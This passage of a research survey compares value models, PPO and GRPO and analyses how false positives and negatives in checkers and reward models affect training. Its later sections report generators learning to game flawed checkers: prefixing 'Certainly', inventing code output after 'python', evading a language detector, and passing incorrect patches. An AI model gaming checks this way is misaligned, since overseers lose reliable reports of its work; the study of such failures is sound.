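*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) argues that ordinary value models fail because they have to give an estimate immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps each time it reads a text. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such network, however large, can solve certain problems that a computer can solve quickly. Theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions are that hard to compute. The limit no longer applies if the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers.

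The proof concerns constructed tasks, so it doesn't show that predicting success in mathematics is this hard, but Shan and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained ordinary value models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed generator would succeed, using ten random seeds for each size. The larger models were no more accurate, and results varied a lot between seeds.

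Their alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reads the unfinished solution about once every 120 tokens, reasons about it in writing, and rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt also includes the generator's size and recent success rate, because a better generator is more likely to complete the same partial solution correctly. GPT-5, without training for the task, predicted success with more than twice the mean squared error of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

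A further test asked which of several possible continuations was most likely to succeed:

| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary value model does better than chance here. It had trained on answers from one fixed generator, whereas the value model in the PPO run had to adjust as its generator changed.

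Better predictions led to only slightly better generators. After 200 training steps, GenAC averaged 51.90% on six mathematics tests. VC-PPO averaged 50.85% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.23%, and GRPO averaged 49.96%. GenAC had only one run, and its whole lead over VC-PPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems. Each GenAC training step also took about 2.1 times as much computation as an ordinary PPO step.

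GenAC predicted success clearly better than TPPO predicted changes in it, yet TPPO reported much larger gains over PPO. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they give little support to the idea that a generator improves in proportion to its value model's accuracy.

### Is the update recipe at fault?

Li and colleagues defend the ordinary value model, arguing that PPO's instability on long answers comes from making too many updates on each batch. Among 74 of their runs, they counted a run as failed if the randomness of the generator's choices collapsed or grew out of control.

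| Updates per batch | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| More than one | 29 | 23 |
| One | 45 | 8 |
| One, with 1,024 answers per batch | 25 | 0 |

The last row is part of the row above it. With a single update, clipping has no effect, so the stability must come from small steps averaged over many answers. Hu and colleagues also made one generator update per batch.

These runs weren't a controlled experiment, because they differed in starting model, length limit and score, and the large-batch group included the final, improved version of the method. Training also doesn't always fail with several updates per batch. In the *TPPO* experiments, PPO made two per batch and still greatly improved both models.

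The argument is also about stability, not credit assignment. One of these stable runs produced the value model that could hardly rank two attempts at the same problem after 1,000 tokens.

The value model was good at judging complete answers, however. Li and colleagues froze it and used a yes-or-no version of its prediction in place of the checker. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 40.0% to 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the checker. When they used the raw prediction as the reward, the generator's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, because the value model gave lower values to longer answers even when they were equally correct.

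### PPO and GRPO under matched conditions

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that GRPO's baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the answer and becomes less accurate as the answer gets longer. They weight tokens by position instead of training a value model. Their method beat GRPO by more than 3 points on average, but they didn't compare it with PPO.

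The table lists average accuracy on mathematics tests from experiments that trained the same model on the same data with both methods. In the Qwen experiments, both methods also drew eight answers per problem. The sources used different tests, so accuracy isn't comparable between them.

| Source | Model | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.08% | 38.76% |
| Shan and colleagues, three runs each | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.96% | 50.85% (VC-PPO) |
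| *TPPO* | Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| *TPPO* | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| *TPPO* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0% | 16.3% |

Neither PPO nor GRPO is consistently more accurate. They differ by at most 1 point on Qwen, and GRPO's clearest win is on the Llama model. If ordinary value models gave tokens useful credit, PPO should have a consistent lead.

PPO may be more stable in long runs. In Gong and colleagues' experiments with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, GRPO got worse after about 400 steps, while PPO kept improving. The table shows their GRPO result from step 400 and their PPO result from step 600. The other sources don't report such a decline, though Shan and colleagues' runs ended at step 200.

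GRPO takes about 0.6 times as much computation per step as PPO when both use the same number of answers. Shan and colleagues count 10 units of computation per token for GRPO, made up of 2 for writing the token, 2 for recomputing its probability and 6 for training. In PPO, a value model of the same size as the language model adds 2 for reading the token and 6 for training, which makes 18. VC-PPO's pretraining adds to PPO's total.

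Unlike GRPO, PPO also has to keep the value model and its training data in memory. When Li and colleagues froze their value model, peak memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU and each step took 28% less time.

PPO can learn from a single answer per prompt, while GRPO needs at least two and usually uses eight or more. In the *TPPO* experiments, PPO reached 37.4% on Qwen3-8B-Base with one answer per problem and 37.5% with eight. The value model is therefore most useful when answers take a lot of time or compute to produce or check, as when a coding agent works for an hour before its tests run.

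## How much error in the feedback can training tolerate?

The generator and the value model both learn from the score, so an error in it affects both. The harm depends mainly on whether the generator can learn to cause the error. If a checker rejects one right answer in five for reasons unrelated to the text, the errors average out over many samples. But if it accepts any answer that contains a certain word, training makes that word more frequent.

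### Random errors

Let the true score r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right answer with probability b, the false-negative rate. On average, a wrong answer then scores a and a right one scores 1 − b, so

expected score = a + (1 − a − b) r

Right answers still score higher than wrong ones as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1 the score carries no information, and above 1 training favours wrong answers.

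Adding a to every answer's score doesn't change the best generator under the KL penalty, but shrinking the gap between right and wrong answers does. PPO now maximises 1 − a − b times the average true score, minus β times the KL distance. Dividing by 1 − a − b shows that the best generator is the same as for the true score with a penalty weight of

β / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the effective weight is 0.05/0.7, or 0.071. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million tries, these errors lower the best generator's success rate from 99.8% to 55%. Lowering β to 0.035 would restore the rate to 99.8%.

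Random errors also make the updates noisier, especially when success is rare. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the checker accepts about 100 wrong answers and, on average, 0.8 right ones among 1,000 answers. The wrong answers push the generator in many different directions, so their effects cancel out, but only over many more samples. False negatives alone do less harm here, because every answer the checker accepts is right.

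A program normally returns the same result for the same text, so its errors are not strictly random. They behave like random errors if the generator cannot learn anything that predicts them.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The derivation assumed that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that the checker always accepts a fixed tenth of the reference model's wrong answers and never accepts the rest. The false-positive rate on the reference model's answers is still 0.1. But the accepted wrong answers now score 1 every time, while right answers still average 0.8.

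If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.05, the best generator is right over 99.99% of the time when false positives are random, but about 4% of the time when they are predictable in this way. In the predictable case, the false-positive rate would rise from 10% to nearly 100% during training, and 1 − a − b would fall from 0.7 to about −0.2. Error rates measured on the starting model's answers therefore can't guarantee a good result.

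The false negatives make the outcome in this example worse. Without them, right answers and accepted wrong answers would score the same, and the best generator would keep the reference model's mix of the two, in which 71% of answers are right.

### How often real scores are wrong

Human labels are noisy. Ziegler and his fellow researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, but with their hired labellers on only 38% to 46%.

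The reward models in Huang and colleagues' 2024 reproduction agreed with the labels on 63% to 69% of validation pairs. Some of the disagreements must come from errors in the labels. Coste and colleagues used a 25% label error rate in their simulation. If the same share of these labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 75% of them. A reward model that matched 69% would be right on 88% of pairs, and one that matched 63% would be right on 76%.

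For checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected results from 58 studies. These are three of the measurements, the first two on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and the third on answers that included artificially corrupted ones:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare final answers | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
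| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, an error that a generator could learn to exploit.

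*TinyV* found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were right. The false-negative rate b is a different figure, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If a checker rejected half of all answers, 38.5% of those were right, and every accepted answer was right, b would be about 28%.

Test suites mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct programs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a program that searched repeatedly for loopholes found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

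All three checkers would be good enough to train with if their errors in the table were random, since the effective KL weight would at most double. The language model's errors clearly aren't random. According to Gupta and Joshi, meaningless symbols and stock openings raised the average false-positive rate of one judge, Llama-3-70B, to 80.6%. In a training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the generator's outputs became "Thought Process:".

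### Random errors in practice

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for PPO in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with λ = 1 and no KL penalty, and reversed the scores of all four sampled answers for a random share of the problems. Reversing the scores for 40% of the problems makes a and b both 0.4, so 1 − a − b is only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with exact scores and about 5% before training. Training failed when the share was 50%, as the formula predicts.

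Another of their runs makes this tolerance less impressive. In it, they ignored the answers and gave 0.025 points for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the generator reasoned for so long that it ran out of space. If a score that never checks the answer can bring this model to 70%, reaching 72% with noisy scores doesn't require learning much from the correct scores.

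Llama-3.1-8B did far worse, and its accuracy fell to 0 when 30% of scores were reversed. At that error rate, 1 − a − b is 0.4, so the formula predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. A likely mechanism is that a model that seldom succeeds gets most of its positive scores by mistake, and without a KL penalty nothing keeps it close to the original model while those mistakes average out.

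They also used PPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B as a general assistant, once with each of three reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. When GPT-4o compared the assistants, the one trained with the 85%-accurate model led the one trained with the 75%-accurate model by only 4 points in net win rate, but led the one trained with the 65%-accurate model by 25 points. The 65%-accurate model also gave scores bunched around 0.5, which may have hurt training as much as its mistakes did. Huang and colleagues' reward models were in the lower part of the 65–85% range, but accuracies from different datasets aren't comparable, because some pairs are much harder to rank than others.

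In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the threshold with GRPO. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python and varied how often correct answers were marked wrong and wrong answers were marked correct. Accuracy on new problems rose when 1 − a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that, without a KL penalty, random errors slow training but don't change the result it eventually reaches. At 1 − a − b = 0.5, training should take about twice as many steps as it would without errors.

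Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning becomes lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues' generator ended at 20.8% accuracy with exact scores. At 1 − a − b = 0.3, it ended at 16.0% when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mostly false positives. The theory can explain why false positives lowered accuracy more. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and when most programs are wrong, false positives raise that standard deviation more than false negatives do.

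A KL penalty makes random errors even more harmful, because its effective weight grows to β/(1 − a − b). *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026) used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. Random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the penalty wasn't the only cause of the loss.

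Papers also disagree about how much damage errors in individual scores do, and the optimiser may explain why. Lv and colleagues reversed whole groups of scores because they expected errors in individual answers to do little lasting damage. But *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing 10% of individual scores lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. GRPO normalises scores within each group, which could produce this result. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every score leaves the scores equal and gives no gradient, but reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

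### Errors that the generator can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task, which was to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers. They trained with DAPO, a relative of GRPO, and could check every answer exactly. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
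| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

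With "Certainly", the generators started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer scored 1, they had nothing left to learn from. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. The feedback rewarded this habit, which led to wrong answers, so accuracy collapsed.

Feedback with fewer errors could lower accuracy more. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably taught the generator to overestimate or underestimate.

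Egashira and colleagues then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate run for each. The result depended on how often the starting model used the phrase and whether its answers with that phrase were better or worse than average. Answers with "reason step by" and answers with "let me verify" were both slightly worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, and rewarding it made the generator repeat the prompt endlessly, with a final accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the generator reached 89% accuracy without learning to use the phrase. A checker's error rate alone couldn't have predicted this difference.

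A trigger also has to work reliably for generators to exploit it. When the trigger "python" worked only 80% of the time, a right answer scored more on average than a wrong one with the trigger, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, the generators didn't exploit it.

Systematic false negatives can do little harm if the generator can learn to avoid them. One checker rejected every answer in English, so b was close to 1 and training should have had almost no signal. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. If the checker had instead rejected every answer to some kind of problem, the models could not have avoided the rejections by changing how they answered.

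False positives from real tests don't always become exploits. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, compared training on MBPP's incomplete tests with training on repaired ones. The incomplete tests raised the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. A bug that passes one problem's tests may fail the next problem's, so the tests don't reward any general habit. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their multiplication experiment, where they varied the false-positive rate and the number of problems that shared an accepted wrong answer, each eightfold. The number of problems explained 43% of the variation in how training changed the odds of that answer, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

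### Why wrong answers sometimes seem to help

In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. The formula predicts no learning from random scores, so this gain must have come from another source and doesn't show that scores hardly need to be right.

The choice of model and test partly explains such results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that those on Qwen2.5 don't carry over to Llama or OLMo. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. Training may then only have to make the model produce answers it has already learned. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong scores also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle.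 The benefit may depend on how well a model can already do a task, whichever family it belongs to.

Mistakes in preparing the data explain another part of the apparent tolerance. Earlier work had reported that training on "100% incorrect" reference answers lowered accuracy by only about 5%. A summary of later research by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that many of those answers were actually correct. When the answers really were wrong, accuracy fell by over 9%. These wrong answers were a model's own mistakes rather than random errors, and the harm grew steadily with their number. Even so, the loss was much smaller than the collapse one would expect from rewarding only wrong answers. The generator can still learn to finish its reasoning and present an answer clearly, which raises accuracy whatever the reference answer is.

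### Errors that speed up training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a wrong score can also make learning faster. They sort errors by how they change the true score during policy-gradient training:

- **Harmful errors** give a bad answer a high score, or a middling score that is still above the generator's average.
- **Benign errors** affect answers that the generator almost never writes, or give a low score to an answer that doesn't deserve the top score.
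- **Beneficial errors** give a low score to a mediocre answer that the generator would otherwise settle on.

The last case follows from how the policy gradient works. If each answer has its own logit, that logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer scores 1 with a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 with a probability of 30%, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.44. The mediocre answer's logit then rises by 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 per unit of step size, and the best answer's by only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, so the mediocre answer comes to dominate and the best one becomes even rarer.

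If the mediocre answer were wrongly scored −1, only the best one would have a positive advantage. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and logits that don't affect one another. In a real network, learning a mediocre answer can also help the model learn a similar but better one.

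In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One version gave the model 0.5 points for each instruction it followed, and the other gave it 1 point for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing scoring taught both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both scoring methods usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

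They also trained four language models with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. Ordinary ranking accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would produce the best generator. A modified measure ignored ranking mistakes when the worse answers all scored below the generator's average. It usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. None of these experiments used PPO. PPO's first update on each batch follows the same kind of gradient, so the attraction to mediocre answers should also occur there, but its strength may differ.

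### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can reverse their effect on the average score. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected score = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.286 and a rejected one −0.143. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, the same as with error-free feedback. But the correction magnifies the noise and becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1.

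For PPO, this correction has mostly the same effect as lowering β. Without a KL penalty, whitening the advantages cancels the correction, because it removes any constant shift or change of scale. GRPO's normalisation also cancels it, so Cai and colleagues apply the correction after normalising.

Their forward correction needs only b. It multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by b and that of a rejected answer by b − 1. These weights equal the observed score minus (1 − b), so the method is equivalent to using 1 − b as a baseline. A constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so any benefit must come from less noisy gradients or from replacing GRPO's own normalisation.

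Sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model during training gives an estimate of b, the share of correct answers that the rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400, and the language model overturns 6 of 40 sampled rejections. That suggests that about 60 of the 400 rejected answers were correct, so b is about 60/660, or 9%. The estimate assumes that the language model is right and that the rules never accept a wrong answer.

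Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. In other experiments, the *TinyV* system gained 2.6 to 2.8 points by having a small model recheck every rejected answer, which added 6% to the time per step. Rechecking also works when the errors depend on the answer, a case that violates the assumption behind the formulas. When the reference answers were a model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

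Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with an exact one on some training steps to counter false positives that the generator can learn. Using the exact checker on every tenth step prevented most of the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses. With "python", accuracy still collapsed unless they used the exact checker on every second step. Even then, the generators usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.
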